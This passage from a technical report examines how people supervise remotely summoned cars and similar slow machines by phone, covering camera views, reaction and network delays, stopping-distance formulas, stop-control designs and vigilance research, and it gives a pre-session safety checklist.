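The most recent of these experiments varied the camera's position. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) asked 37 people at a 49-inch monitor to find a gap in oncoming traffic and release a simulated automated vehicle into a left turn. The participants did this with three camera views (from the driver's position, from above and behind, and from directly overhead), with and without fog, and with and without boxes drawn around relevant road users.

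Fog that cut visibility to 25 m led to more collisions and lowered people's ratings of their own awareness. The boxes largely cancelled these effects, although people took longer to decide with them. Camera position made little difference overall, and the researchers concluded that it matters little as long as the relevant objects are visible.

That condition is hard for a phone supervisor to meet. In the simulation, the driver's-eye camera showed pedestrians only once they were nearly 8 m ahead of the vehicle, while the overhead camera showed them from about 16 m behind it. Checking what a feed includes before relying on it is therefore more useful than worrying about its angle.

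Boxes around road users would be a sensible addition to a phone app, where people are only millimetres tall. A simulator can draw a box around every road user because it has the position of each one, but a real car can draw boxes only around what it has detected. The supervisor is there mainly to notice what the car has not detected, and someone who gets used to the boxes may stop looking for anything without one.

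### Faults that people hear before they see

Some problems hardly show in a picture, such as a wheel scraping along a kerb or a bumper pressing against a plastic post. In *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Williams (2012) tested how much sound helps people notice faults. Thirty-two people, half of them pilots, supervised a simulated unmanned aircraft for about 40 minutes, during which the engine and the heading control each failed.

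Without sound, a quarter of the participants did not respond to an engine failure within five seconds, even though the engine reading on the screen had turned red. With engine noise and an audible alarm, everybody responded in time. Williams could not tell whether the noise or the alarm made the difference.

Sound did not help with heading failures, probably because many participants were already watching the heading closely. Three of the eight pilots without sound reacted before the warning appeared, and none of the pilots with sound did. Some participants noticed the drift but waited for the warning with the cursor over the button. An alarm can therefore alert people to problems they are not watching for, but it can also lead them to wait when they have already seen the problem. In a phone app, an alert that the car is close to an obstacle could have both effects.

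Mutzenich also tested sound and found it made no difference, but people could answer all those questions from the picture. The two results are compatible if sound mainly helps with events people are not looking at. Neither experiment tested felt motion, so neither helps estimate what a supervisor loses by not feeling the car touch something.

A supervisor who watches from behind a shop window, or with headphones in, gives up whatever warning the sounds around the car would provide.

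### Where Tesla tells owners to look

Tesla's advice has changed with the app. *Smart Summon*, a chapter in an older Model Y manual for cars with a 65 m range, required the owner to keep a clear line of sight. The app showed only a map, with a blue dot for the owner and a red arrow for the car, so it could not show a pedestrian. The *Smart Summon* chapter in the manual for cars with a 6 m range was blunter: "There is no need to look at the mobile app". The owner had to hold down the button and watch the car and its path.

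In the current manual, Tesla adds camera pictures "for better supervision" and to check that the surroundings are clear. Tesla no longer consistently requires line of sight, and it gives no advice on how to divide attention between the car and the screen.

A supervisor who follows the older advice has one thing to watch, sees it without picture delay, and usually gets the larger image at ordinary car park distances, but cannot see two sides of the car. The advice works best at short range, where the supervisor can take a few steps to one side to see a hidden area.

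Camera pictures show some of the sides of the car that the supervisor can't see, and they help most at long range. They can also reveal a camera fault. According to Tesla, the car displays a message on the instrument cluster when something blocks a camera. That message doesn't help someone standing outside, so a blurred or white picture in the app may be the supervisor's only clue. But the pictures can tempt the supervisor to summon a car that is out of sight.

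After looking down from the car to the pictures, the supervisor has to refocus and then work out how the picture relates to the car park in front of them. For example, when the car is driving towards the supervisor, a pedestrian on the left of its front camera's picture is on the supervisor's right.

Rabe and Hansman (2016), in *Understanding the Effect of Cognitive Reference Frames on Unmanned Aircraft Operations*, studied this kind of mental rotation in four simulator experiments with 80 people. Participants had to match up a map, a view from the aircraft and the picture from its camera. They got their bearings and found targets faster when the displays faced the same way. A north arrow on the camera picture helped with simple orientation but made no significant difference to finding targets. This was a military drone task with several displays, so the times do not apply to a car park,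 but the difficulty probably does, and a small arrow in a phone app may not be enough to remove it.

A car at 6 miles per hour covers 5.4 m during a two-second look at the phone. The simplest way to keep the car from moving unwatched is to let go of the button before looking down. Tesla lets the owner resume an Actually Smart Summon session by pressing the button again, so the car stands in the aisle for only a few seconds. Pausing is better than glancing at the phone while the car is moving, unless the car would stop in the path of another vehicle.

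This suggests that the supervisor should use the pictures to check the areas they cannot see while the car is standing still, and watch directly while it is moving. The hardest case is a car that has to reverse out of a bay with its rear hidden from the supervisor. The rear picture matters most then, but it is a poor substitute for walking to where they can see the back of the car.

### A check before each session

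The following procedure is for a summoned car, but most of it also works for other ground vehicles. Steps 1 and 2 need doing once for each combination of car, phone and app version, and the remaining steps before every session.

1. **Find out what the pictures leave out.** With the car parked, put a bag or a traffic cone beside each bumper, each front wing and the middle of each side in turn. Note which positions appear on the phone. Tesla's live pictures work only on a phone that is set up as a key to the car.
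2. **Find out how small things look.** Ask someone to crouch 5 m from the car and look for them on the phone outdoors, in daylight. If they are hard to find when you know where they are, do not count on the pictures to reveal a child.
3. **Walk around the car and along the route.** Look for low kerbs, thin posts and anything hanging, and for gaps between parked vehicles where somebody could step out. Clean the cameras.
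4. **Choose where to stand.** Pick a place off one corner of the car, out of its path, with a view of the whole route. Favour the side where people are most likely to appear. If the car will reverse first, make sure you can see its rear.
5. **Name the largest area you cannot see from there.** Check it on the phone if step 1 showed that the cameras cover it. If they do not, move, ask someone to stand where they can see it and shout, or drive the car out yourself.
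6. **Look at each picture before pressing the button.** Check for snow, dirt, glare and a frozen image, and work out which side of the picture is your left. Do this promptly, because cars without Tesla's paid Premium Connectivity service show only two minutes of live pictures, although the limit does not apply while Summon is moving the car.
7. **Look up, then start.** Check the hidden area last, since it can fill again within seconds. Keep your eyes on the car and its path while it moves, and let go of the button if you lose sight of either or want to look at the phone.

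## Working out whether the supervisor can stop the machine in time

A supervisor with a good view still needs enough room to stop the car. This formula gives the distance:

stopping distance = speed × (reaction time + link delay) + speed² ÷ (2 × braking deceleration)

The first part is the distance the car covers before its brakes start to work. Reaction time runs from when the hazard comes into view until the supervisor's thumb leaves the button, and link delay runs from then until the brakes respond. The second part is the braking distance. A car that slows steadily takes speed ÷ deceleration seconds to stop and averages half its starting speed, so it travels speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration). Speeds must be in metres per second, which means dividing km/h by 3.6.

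Suppose the supervisor reacts in 1.0 s, the link delay is 0.3 s and the car brakes at 3 m/s², a firm stop but well short of an emergency one. At 10 km/h the car rolls 3.6 m before the brakes respond and another 1.3 m while braking. The total stopping distance is 4.9 m, about the length of the car.

A supervisor who watches only the screen has to add the picture delay to the link delay. A glance away adds its full length if the hazard appears just as the supervisor looks away. The bottom row of the table combines a 1.5 s glance with a poor connection that takes 1 s, instead of 0.3 s, to deliver the command.

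| Situation | 10 km/h | 5 km/h | 1 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the car directly | 4.9 m | 2.1 m | 0.4 m |
| Watching only the screen, with 0.2 s picture delay | 5.5 m | 2.4 m | 0.4 m |
| Watching directly, with a 1.5 s glance away and 1 s link delay | 11.0 m | 5.2 m | 1.0 m |

At these speeds, the car covers most of its stopping distance before it starts to slow. Even at 10 km/h, that part is nearly three-quarters of the 4.9 m. Brakes twice as strong would save 0.6 m, while the car travels 4.2 m during the glance alone. Braking distance matters more on ice or loose gravel. If the car can slow at only 1 m/s², its braking distance at 10 km/h grows from 1.3 m to 3.9 m.

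### Hazards that are too close for any supervisor

The same quantities give the time budget, which is how long the supervisor has to let go:

time budget = distance to the hazard ÷ speed − speed ÷ (2 × braking deceleration) − link delay

A car reversing at 3 km/h will hit a post 0.5 m behind it in 0.6 s. Allowing for the time the command takes to arrive and the brakes take to work, the supervisor has 0.16 s to lift their thumb off the button. People take longer than that to press a button when a light they are waiting for comes on.

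The next table gives the time budget for a stationary hazard, again with a 0.3 s link delay and 3 m/s² braking. A supervisor who reacts in 1.0 s can stop the machine in time only if the budget is at least 1.0 s.

| Distance when the hazard becomes visible | 1 km/h | 3 km/h | 5 km/h | 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1.5 s | 0.2 s | None | None |
| 1 m | 3.3 s | 0.8 s | 0.2 s | None |
| 2 m | 6.9 s | 2.0 s | 0.9 s | None |
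| 5 m | 17.7 s | 5.6 s | 3.1 s | 1.0 s |

A car that starts from rest gives the supervisor slightly more time. If it accelerates at 1 m/s² up to 3 km/h, it takes about a second to reach the post. But the supervisor expects the car to move, so the first second of movement does not look like a fault.

That points to a problem with the time budget, which assumes that a hazard becomes visible at a definite moment. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), a paper on how road users respond to conflicts, notes that real traffic often has no clear event from which to start timing a reaction. It describes an approach in which people respond as surprising evidence builds up. The post was visible all along, so the supervisor has to notice that the car is not going to stop for it.

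A supervisor who waits to see whether the machine will brake is usually too late to prevent a collision, however closely they are watching. Suppose a car moving at 5 km/h normally brakes at 2 m/s² and stops half a metre from a wall. It starts to brake just under 1 m from the wall. If it fails to brake, the supervisor must let go before it is 0.74 m away, but the car covers the distance between those two points in less than 0.2 s, which is too fast for the supervisor to react. The supervisor could let go well before every wall instead, but that would interrupt many manoeuvres that would have ended safely.

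Either the car or a person checking before it moves has to deal with these hazards. For Dumb Summon, the straight-line version, Tesla says the "Bumper Clearance" setting lets the owner choose how far from an object the car should stop. The setting applies only to objects the car detects directly in its path, so somebody has to walk behind the car first to look for anything the cameras could miss, such as a thin post.

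The formula also gives the highest speed at which the supervisor can stop the machine within a known clear distance. With the same assumptions, 2 m of clear ground allows 4.7 km/h, 1 m allows 2.5 km/h and 0.5 m allows 1.3 km/h.

### How quickly people react

The one-second reaction time is an assumption. No one seems to have published a measurement of how long people take to let go of a phone button when the car they are supervising goes wrong. The closest experiments used desktop monitors, driving simulators and a control station for a truck.

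Hoffmann, Willert and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the Influence of Image Quality on Operator Reaction Times*, asked 34 people to watch videos filmed from a car and brake when a ball rolled into the road. The participants kept a foot on the brake pedal throughout, much as a supervisor keeps a thumb on the button. They reacted in 0.58 s on average with a clear picture and 0.94 s with the most heavily compressed one. With that compression, one person missed the ball in one video.

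These times are probably close to the best a supervisor could manage. The participants knew what kind of event to expect, had nothing else to do and watched for no more than a minute at a time. They also said that the ball's movement made it easy to spot even in a poor picture, and that something stationary might be harder to spot.

Remote driving systems compress the video more when the connection weakens. If a phone app does the same, a weak signal can delay the picture, blur it and slow the stop command at the same time.

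People take longer to respond when they have to switch from watching to acting. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) reports that drivers in a simulated automated car took 2.63 s on average to respond to a demand to take over. The paper also gives 3.55 s for unexpected events, but that figure is the measured average multiplied by 1.35, a factor from earlier work. Some of the 2.63 s may not apply to a phone supervisor, who doesn't have to move their hands to a wheel. However, the drivers were told when to act, and a phone supervisor may have to notice the problem without a signal.

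A trial in north-east England used a real 40-tonne truck that drove itself between a supplier and a Nissan factory. *Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2024) reports how quickly trained remote drivers responded when the truck requested their help. On average, they moved a hand or spoke after 2.9 s if they had been monitoring the truck and 8.2 s if they had been reading on a tablet, partly because they had to put the tablet down. They took 6.1 s after monitoring and 10.3 s after reading to decide whether the truck should go or to start driving it. Few trained remote drivers were available, so the size of the difference is more informative than the exact averages.

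A phone supervisor needs only to let go, which is a much simpler decision than whether a truck can proceed. But nobody prompts them.

The table below applies the formula to four of these measured times, with 0.2 s of picture delay, 0.3 s of link delay for the command and braking at 3 m/s². The results for trucks are rough because those drivers were responding to a request and had no reason to hurry.

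| Measured reaction | Time | 10 km/h | 5 km/h | 1 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball on a clear video | 0.58 s | 4.3 m | 1.8 m | 0.3 m |
| Ball on a heavily compressed video | 0.94 s | 5.3 m | 2.3 m | 0.4 m |
| Truck's request, after monitoring | 2.9 s | 10.8 m | 5.1 m | 1.0 m |
| Truck's request, after reading | 8.2 s | 25.5 m | 12.4 m | 2.4 m |

A reaction time of one second is a fair assumption for an attentive supervisor who already suspects trouble. For someone who has watched the same car arrive safely every day for a month, 2 or 3 s is a safer assumption. A supervisor who is reading messages will react too late to protect anything closer than the far side of the car park.

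More recent work has not filled the gap. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 people monitor simulated cars and drones as other vehicles converged on them. Participants rated their own awareness higher when a vest vibrated to show where the hazards were, and did not report a higher workload. This suggests a vibrating phone could help if the machine has detected the hazard. But the researchers did not time anyone's reactions.

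### How long the picture and the command take

*Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists camera exposure, video encoding, transmission, display and the vehicle's own response as sources of delay. Only transmission depends on the mobile network.

The most useful measurements come from *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used commercial mobile networks to connect a stationary research car in a Luxembourg car park to a remote driving station in a nearby building. They turned the station's steering wheel and timed how long the car's wheel took to follow. They also lit a lamp in front of the car's camera and timed how long the light took to appear on the station's monitor. Each network test produced more than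 100 measurements.

The median picture delay was 202 ms on 4G and 190 ms on 5G, and the median command delay was 318 ms on 4G and 311 ms on 5G. On either network, the two delays add up to about half a second, during which a car at 10 km/h travels 1.4 m.

The network accounted for very little of the delay. Provost and colleagues estimated that the command took about 10 ms to cross the 5G network and the picture about 15 ms. The steering system and its controller took about 270 ms to respond, and the camera took about 120 ms to deliver an image. If the car stops late, a faster phone contract may therefore help very little.

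The 0.3 s link delay in the worked cases matches the Luxembourg command delay for steering. Brakes may respond faster or slower, and a phone app may send its commands by a longer route than a research station does. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues, 2025) reported an average picture delay of 202 ms in 100 earlier measurements and concluded that remote driving could be safe below 20 km/h with that delay. Both papers come from the same research group, so their agreement shows that the group's system is consistent but is weaker evidence about other systems.

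A train trial gives some independent support. Europe's Rail's *D38.2 Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (2026) reports picture delays of 150 to 200 ms on most runs. But when a music festival brought 17,500 visitors next to the test site, their phones competed with the train for the same network, and remote operation became impossible. The car park of a stadium or shopping centre may have the same problem when the most people are walking through it, so the average delay on a quiet morning is a poor guide to the delay at those times.

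A direct radio link avoids the public network, but it can also be slow. *Athena* (2026) reports 1,000 tests of a rescue robot's wireless stop button in each of five settings, including behind a pillar at 3 m and through a building wall at 12 m. The button worked reliably in all five, but in the worst case the radio delay roughly doubled the time a human takes to react.

Some projects set a limit on delay in advance. VALU3S's *Transmission line latency*, a requirement from a European project on testing automated systems, allows at most 200 ms for video and 50 ms for commands on a 1,890 kg tow truck with a top speed of 5 km/h. These limits cover data transfer but not braking time. ISO (2025), the international standards body, addresses distance in its standard on remote support for low-speed automated vehicles, which includes requirements for the "allowable distance error due to latency". That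 distance is speed multiplied by delay, and a buyer can ask a manufacturer for it.

Tesla's manual gives no such figure. According to the manual, a car using Dumb Summon stops "immediately" when the owner releases the button, but the same set of steps includes a warning about a slight delay. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it noted that users experienced a longer delay with Actually Smart Summon than with Smart Summon, but it didn't give a number.

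### Why the delay limits for remote driving do not carry over

Researchers have often looked for the delay at which remote driving gets worse. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people steer a simulated robot with delays from 0 to 500 ms. Speed and accuracy first dropped significantly between 200 and 300 ms. In *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*, by Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), 20 people steered a simulated car through a lane-change course and hit more cones once the delay exceeded 300 ms. In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025) had 29 people drive a simulated urban route and found no significant difference between delays of 50 and 150 ms.

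Every extra 100 ms of delay in a stop command lets a machine moving at 10 km/h travel another 28 cm, so there is no safe threshold below which delay stops mattering. The limits of 200 or 300 ms come from steering, where a driver continuously turns the wheel, sees the result and corrects it. People can compensate for short delays, but with a long delay each correction comes too late and causes another error. A stop command happens once and involves no such corrections, so a delay under those limits isn't necessarily safe for a phone supervisor.

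Remote drivers can also change their speed in response to the delay. Chen's participants slowed down as the delay grew, whereas Lim's drove faster at the longest delays, which Lim and colleagues interpret as putting arrival ahead of safety. A supervisor using Summon cannot change the car's speed, because the car sets it.

One result from this research, that operators may not recognise a change in delay, does apply to phones. *Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025) reports on three simulator experiments in which the delay changed between laps, ranging from 74 to 289 ms. Of the 114 participants, 88 had not been told that the delay would change, and only three of those 88 mentioned a difference in delay. Others blamed stiff brakes, sensitive steering or their own tiredness. In a further experiment, 18 people drove a real car remotely, and one of them noticed no difference even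 when the delay rose from 155 to 495 ms.

If drivers who are constantly steering and braking miss changes in delay, a supervisor who releases a button a few times per trip is unlikely to notice them. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) also reviews earlier research that found varying delay harder to handle than constant delay. An app could display the current delay, or not start when the delay is too long.

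### Timing a particular car

If the manufacturer gives no figure for the delay, the supervisor can measure it with a second phone. This requires an empty, level site with nobody near the car.

To measure the picture delay, a tester can put a running stopwatch in front of one of the car's cameras and film the stopwatch and the app's picture of it in the same shot. The difference between the two displayed times is the delay. Testouri and colleagues used essentially this method, with an error of about 50 ms, which is accurate enough for a car park.

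To test the stop command, the supervisor can draw a chalk line across the car's path, release the button as the front bumper crosses it, and measure how far the car goes past the line. Because the supervisor can see the car approaching the line, their reaction time hardly affects the result. Under the assumptions in the worked cases, a car travelling at 5 km/h should stop 0.74 m past the line. If it travels 1.5 m instead, and brakes at 3 m/s², the link delay is about 0.85 s.

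The test needs at least 20 runs, including some at the far end of the range and some at the busiest hour when the site can be kept clear. Planning should use the longest distance measured, because the average would be too short to cover the longest stops, which could hit someone. Adding the distance the car covers in 2 or 3 s allows for a supervisor who is not expecting trouble.

### Does low speed make this harmless?

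A short delay in stopping the car matters less at walking pace because a slow car does less damage. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 5 km/h has a quarter of the energy it has at 10 km/h, and at 1 km/h it has a hundredth. Low speed also gives most people time to step aside, and it lets the supervisor prevent some collisions that would be unavoidable at higher speeds. For example, at 1 km/h a supervisor who reacts in 1.0 s can stop the car before it hits a post half a metre away.

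Swiss tests seem to support the objection. In *When no one is behind the wheel*, Sauvain interviewed the leaders of a project for the Swiss federal roads office in which operators drove two automated vehicles remotely. At up to 6 km/h, the operators judged delays of up to 850 ms workable, and they could still manoeuvre at 1,000 to 1,250 ms if they concentrated more. The project leaders said delay has almost no effect on safety when the operator only monitors or assists, because the vehicle drives itself.

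However, the tests behind the 850 ms figure used slalom and parking courses with cones, not people stepping out from behind a van. At 6 km/h, a vehicle travels 1.4 m in 850 ms. The claim about monitoring also depends on the vehicle stopping by itself for anything in its way. The test vehicles did so reliably, even for leaves and plastic bags. A phone supervisor's stop command matters most when the car has missed something, and the car then keeps moving throughout the delay.

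Some injuries depend little on speed. A wheel that rolls over a foot carries about a quarter of the car's weight, whether at 1 km/h or 10 km/h. A car can also trap someone against a wall, and an electric motor can push hard from a standstill. Even at 1 km/h, the car moves 36 cm during a one-second reaction and a 0.3-second link delay. That is more than the space between the bumper and the legs of a person squeezing past it.

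A low speed limit on the summoned car does not slow anyone else down. If a van is reversing towards the car at 10 km/h, releasing the button stops the car but not the van. A very slow car also spends longer in the way. A car 4.7 m long needs about 4 s to clear a 6 m aisle completely at 10 km/h, and nearly 39 s at 1 km/h.

It would make more sense for the car to move slowly only where hazards are close. Posts, walls and neighbouring cars are nearest during the first 2 m of the trip, which takes about seven seconds with a 1 km/h limit. After that, the car can speed up as far as the clear distance ahead allows.

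## Choosing the stop control and keeping the supervisor attentive

The stopping distances worked out so far assume a hold-to-move control, which stops the machine when the supervisor lifts a thumb. Other designs are possible. With tap-to-stop, one tap starts the machine and another stops it. Some cars can keep moving as long as the driver walks along with them. A machine can also stop by itself when it detects an obstacle and prompt the supervisor to choose what to do.

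The table gives the likely result when something goes wrong on the supervisor's side. The details depend on the app and the machine.

| The supervisor... | Hold-to-move | Tap-to-stop | Walking along | Stop and ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panics | Stops if they let go, but not if they clutch the phone with a thumb on the button | Stops only if they hit the right part of the screen | Stops if they freeze, but may keep moving if they run | Has already stopped, if it detected the hazard |
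| Gets distracted | Keeps moving while the thumb stays down | Keeps moving | Keeps moving while they walk | Stops for what it detects, then waits |
| Drops the phone | Stops | Keeps moving until something else stops it | Depends on whether the car tracks the phone or the person | Carries on working, and waits if it has a question |
| Receives a call | Usually stops if the call takes over the screen | Keeps moving, perhaps with the stop button hidden | Keeps moving if they walk and talk | Waits, but they may miss the question |

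Tap-to-stop does worst, as the first version of Summon showed. In 2016, a Consumer Reports tester closed the app while the car was moving, and the car kept going. Pressing any button on the key fob would stop it, but the buttons were unmarked, so someone in a hurry could press the wrong part of the fob. Another tester damaged a wheel against a kerb in his own garage because he could not stop the car in time, even though Summon then moved at only about 1 mile per hour.

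Tapping also takes longer than letting go, because the supervisor has to find the button first. If that takes an extra second, a car at 5 km/h travels another 1.4 m.

A backup check can make tap-to-stop less dangerous, but tap-to-stop still isn't a good control. Summon cancels if the phone goes to sleep, but a dropped phone might stay awake for 30 seconds. At 1 mile per hour, the car would travel 13 m in that time, more than the 12 m that Summon could travel in total according to an older Tesla manual.

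With hold-to-move, most mishaps on the supervisor's side stop the car. CCAV, the British government's unit for automated vehicles, describes the car stopping immediately when the driver releases the button, whether on purpose or by accident. An accidental stop can be a nuisance, but the supervisor can usually press the button again.

The car's response to an incoming call depends on the software, so it needs to be tested. When a call takes over the screen, the phone's operating system normally cancels the touch, and the app has to treat this as a release. If the call appears only as a small banner, the supervisor's thumb may stay on the button while they read who is calling. Anyone setting up phone supervision can test this by calling the phone during a trial run on an empty site. Silencing calls before each session is simpler.

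### Why robot makers also stop the machine on a hard squeeze

Hold-to-move can fail when the person holding the control is startled, a problem that industrial robot makers dealt with long ago. A worker who programs a robot often has to stand within its reach, holding a portable control unit with an enabling switch, which allows the robot to move only while the worker presses it. IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?*, a manufacturer's guide, explains that a startled person may either let go or grip harder, and nobody can predict which, so the switch has three positions. The robot can move while the worker presses the switch lightly, and it stops if they release it or squeeze it hard. Relaxing the grip after a hard squeeze does not restart the robot.

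The American robot safety standard R15.06 requires such a switch on the portable control unit. ManualsLib's *Operation of enabling switches* reproduces a note from the standard about tests in which people held on tighter in an emergency. Control Design's *Machinery Safeguarding Design*, an older trade article, describes this "death grip" as common, citing studies and anecdotes. These sources support designing for both reactions, but neither gives a percentage for how often each one happens.

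Most phone screens register where a finger is but not how hard it presses, so a supervisor who clenches the phone in alarm may keep the car moving. A supervisor standing between a car and a garage wall is in danger, much like a person programming a robot, and the UN's 6 m range makes that position more likely. Someone watching the car from 40 m away may be less likely to clench the phone.

Robot programmers also have two protections that phone supervisors mostly lack. The first is a low speed limit. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, says a robot should move no faster than 250 mm per second (0.9 km/h) while someone programs it. The UN cap for remote parking is eleven times as fast. The second is a separate start control. According to IEC (2020), the international standard for enabling switches, pressing the switch only allows a separate control to start the machine, and releasing it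 stops the machine and prevents a restart. On a phone, the same press usually gives permission and starts the car.

A business that moves vehicles every day could ask for a handheld control with a physical three-position switch and use the phone only for pictures and messages. The handheld control would cost more and give staff another device to charge, but they could feel the switch without looking down. For a private owner who moves a car twice a day, a very low speed is a more realistic protection.

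### Does holding a button prove attention?

Regulators expect the held button to keep the driver attentive as well as to stop the car. GlobalAutoRegs summarises its purpose in the UN rules as "a means to assure driver attentiveness". The UK Government's *Amendment of the Road Vehicles (Construction and Use) Regulations 1986* allows a driver to use a hand-held phone for remote parking only if, among other conditions, the car moves only while the driver continuously activates the app.

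For a held button to show that the car is under effective supervision, all of these have to be true:

1. The car moves only while somebody holds the button.
2. Whoever holds the button intends to move the car.
3. Whoever intends to move the car is watching it.
4. Whoever is watching will notice a hazard.
5. Whoever notices a hazard will let go in time.

The car moves only while somebody holds the button, except for the link delay and braking distance after release. It is also fair to assume that whoever holds the button intends the car to move. Few owners would bother to cheat for a one-minute trip, although people do tie down the safety bars on lawnmowers, and a phone screen responds to some objects as well as to fingers.

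The weakest step is inferring from the supervisor's intention that they are watching the machine. The button detects only a finger on the glass, and a supervisor can keep a thumb there without looking and with very little thought, even while reading a shop sign or talking to a friend.

Railways have more experience of this than carmakers. Train drivers have long had to hold down a pedal or respond to a regular prompt to show that they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which drivers learned to do this automatically and kept doing it correctly even when they had become less vigilant and less aware of the situation.

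Their own experiment supports this. Fourteen professional drivers in a simulator and six on a real train drove before and after an hour-long memory task meant to tire them. The researchers expected tired drivers to miss more activations of the dead man's handle. The drivers' heart rate variability and breathing rate changed as expected, but their behaviour showed no clear sign of fatigue. Twenty drivers are too few to prove that use of the handle never reveals tiredness, and the task may not have tired them enough to affect their driving. Still, correct use of the handle was poor evidence that a driver was fresh.

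A supervisor may fail to notice a hazard or may let go of the control too late, and these failures have different causes. If a post is half a metre behind a reversing car, even an attentive supervisor has too little time to let go. Whether a supervisor who is watching notices a hazard depends partly on how often the machine goes wrong.

Holding the button down is only weak evidence that all is well, but the button is still useful because releasing it is good evidence that something has changed.

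### Watching a machine that hardly ever fails

Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the Second World War. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in small steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

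This matters more for tractors than for cars. A Summon session lasts at most seven and a half minutes, which is too short for much of the decline Mackworth found. If car supervisors stop looking carefully, it is more likely because they expect nothing to happen.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how an automated system's reliability affects how well people monitor it. People flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system dealt with engine faults, some of which it missed. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they caught about a third of its failures. When its reliability kept changing, they caught about 82%. They monitored the system well when they had no other task, so a supervisor who does nothing else during a trip should catch more failures than one who is also loading shopping.

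People are also more likely to miss something when it rarely appears. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered pictures for particular objects, as airport screeners do. The searchers missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

Suppose a car mishandles one trip in 500. An owner who summons it twice a day would need to intervene about once every eight months, far less often than in any of these experiments. The miss rates do not carry over directly, because a car heading for a wall is much easier to see than a small object in a cluttered picture. Still, there is no reason to think that owners become more watchful after eight months without a problem.

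A software update that makes the car safer can therefore make the supervisor less effective. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes this trade-off in general terms. With more automation, routine results improve, but people monitor less closely and respond less well to failures. Whether the combination is safer depends on which effect is larger. For example, if an update cuts the car's failures from 10 to 5 but the supervisor catches 20% of them instead of 40%, the number of uncaught failures falls from 6 to 4. That is a reduction of only a third, even though the car fails half as often.

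People pay closer attention after a failure, but only briefly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that people checking the work of software agents found hidden faults more often just after an obvious failure, but that one correct result in between reduced this advantage. An owner whose machine has just hit a bollard will probably watch the next trip closely, but may relax soon afterwards.

Practice stops might help on a site with regular supervisors. At a random moment in some trips, the car could flash its headlights, and the supervisor would have to let go. This would give supervisors a reason to watch the car, and their response times could be recorded. If the effect of a failure fades as quickly as it did with the software agents, one practice stop a year would achieve little, and they would have to be part of ordinary work. Practice stops are untested with phone supervisors, who might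 learn to watch for headlights instead of hazards.

A simpler check uses the phone's front camera, which can often detect when the supervisor is looking at the screen. The app could stop the car if they look at the screen for more than a second or so. This would enforce the habit of pausing the car before checking its pictures. It would miss a supervisor who is looking elsewhere, such as at a shop window, because the camera cannot confirm that they are watching the car.

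### Walking instead of pressing

In November 2020, the vehicle manufacturers' body OICA proposed another way to satisfy the UN rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the driver could keep moving instead of continuously pressing the remote control. The car would detect the driver's position and movement, and manoeuvre only while the driver kept walking.

The idea has some advantages. It leaves the driver's hands free and removes the temptation to look down at a button. A driver may have to walk anyway to stay within 6 m of the car, and walking keeps them moving past parked vehicles that would otherwise block their view.

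When OICA presented the proposal to the UN working party GRVA in February 2021, the British expert pointed out that the driver's body would replace the remote as the interface. He asked what would ensure the driver knew how to stop controlling and moving the car.

If the driver holds down a button to keep the car moving, letting go stops it. If the driver walks to keep it moving, the obvious way to stop it is to stand still, but that may be a person's least likely reaction in an emergency. A parent who sees a child step behind the car will probably run towards the child. If the system accepts any continuous movement as permission, the car will keep going while the parent runs. A driver who jumps backwards out of the way may also keep the car moving.

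Germany suggested that a task force examine the question, and France and the Netherlands agreed. GRVA forwarded an amended proposal in May, and the contracting parties adopted it in November 2021 by 34 votes to none, with one abstention.

In January 2026 Japan asked for a correction to the paragraph on walking control, and WP.29 has since adopted the correction. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the corrected rule, the driver must be able to deactivate a walking-control system through "a simple and obvious action that will be recognised by the system".

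This requirement was probably not new in 2026. GlobalAutoRegs describes Japan's draft as fixing a misspelling and a reference to paragraph 3.6.1.1.3, which should have been 5.6.1.1.3. In the Australian Government copy of the regulation, paragraph 5.6.1.1.3 is the general rule that the driver can deactivate the system at any time. The 2021 text therefore seems to have already contained an answer to the British question, but with the wrong paragraph number.

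GlobalAutoRegs' summary does not name the action, which leaves the choice to the manufacturer, so one car might stop when the driver stands still and another when they raise a hand. An action that is obvious to a person can still be hard for a car to recognise at night or when the driver is behind a pillar. A buyer could test both parts of the requirement by asking someone who has not read the manual to stop the car, first calmly and then while hurrying towards a soft dummy placed well clear of the car.

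Walking is no better than a button as proof of attention. People walk while reading their phones every day.

### Driverless tractors and supervision by alert

A tractor may work a field for ten hours, and nobody can watch it closely for that long. The tractor therefore has to detect obstacles itself, while the farmer does other work and responds to messages.

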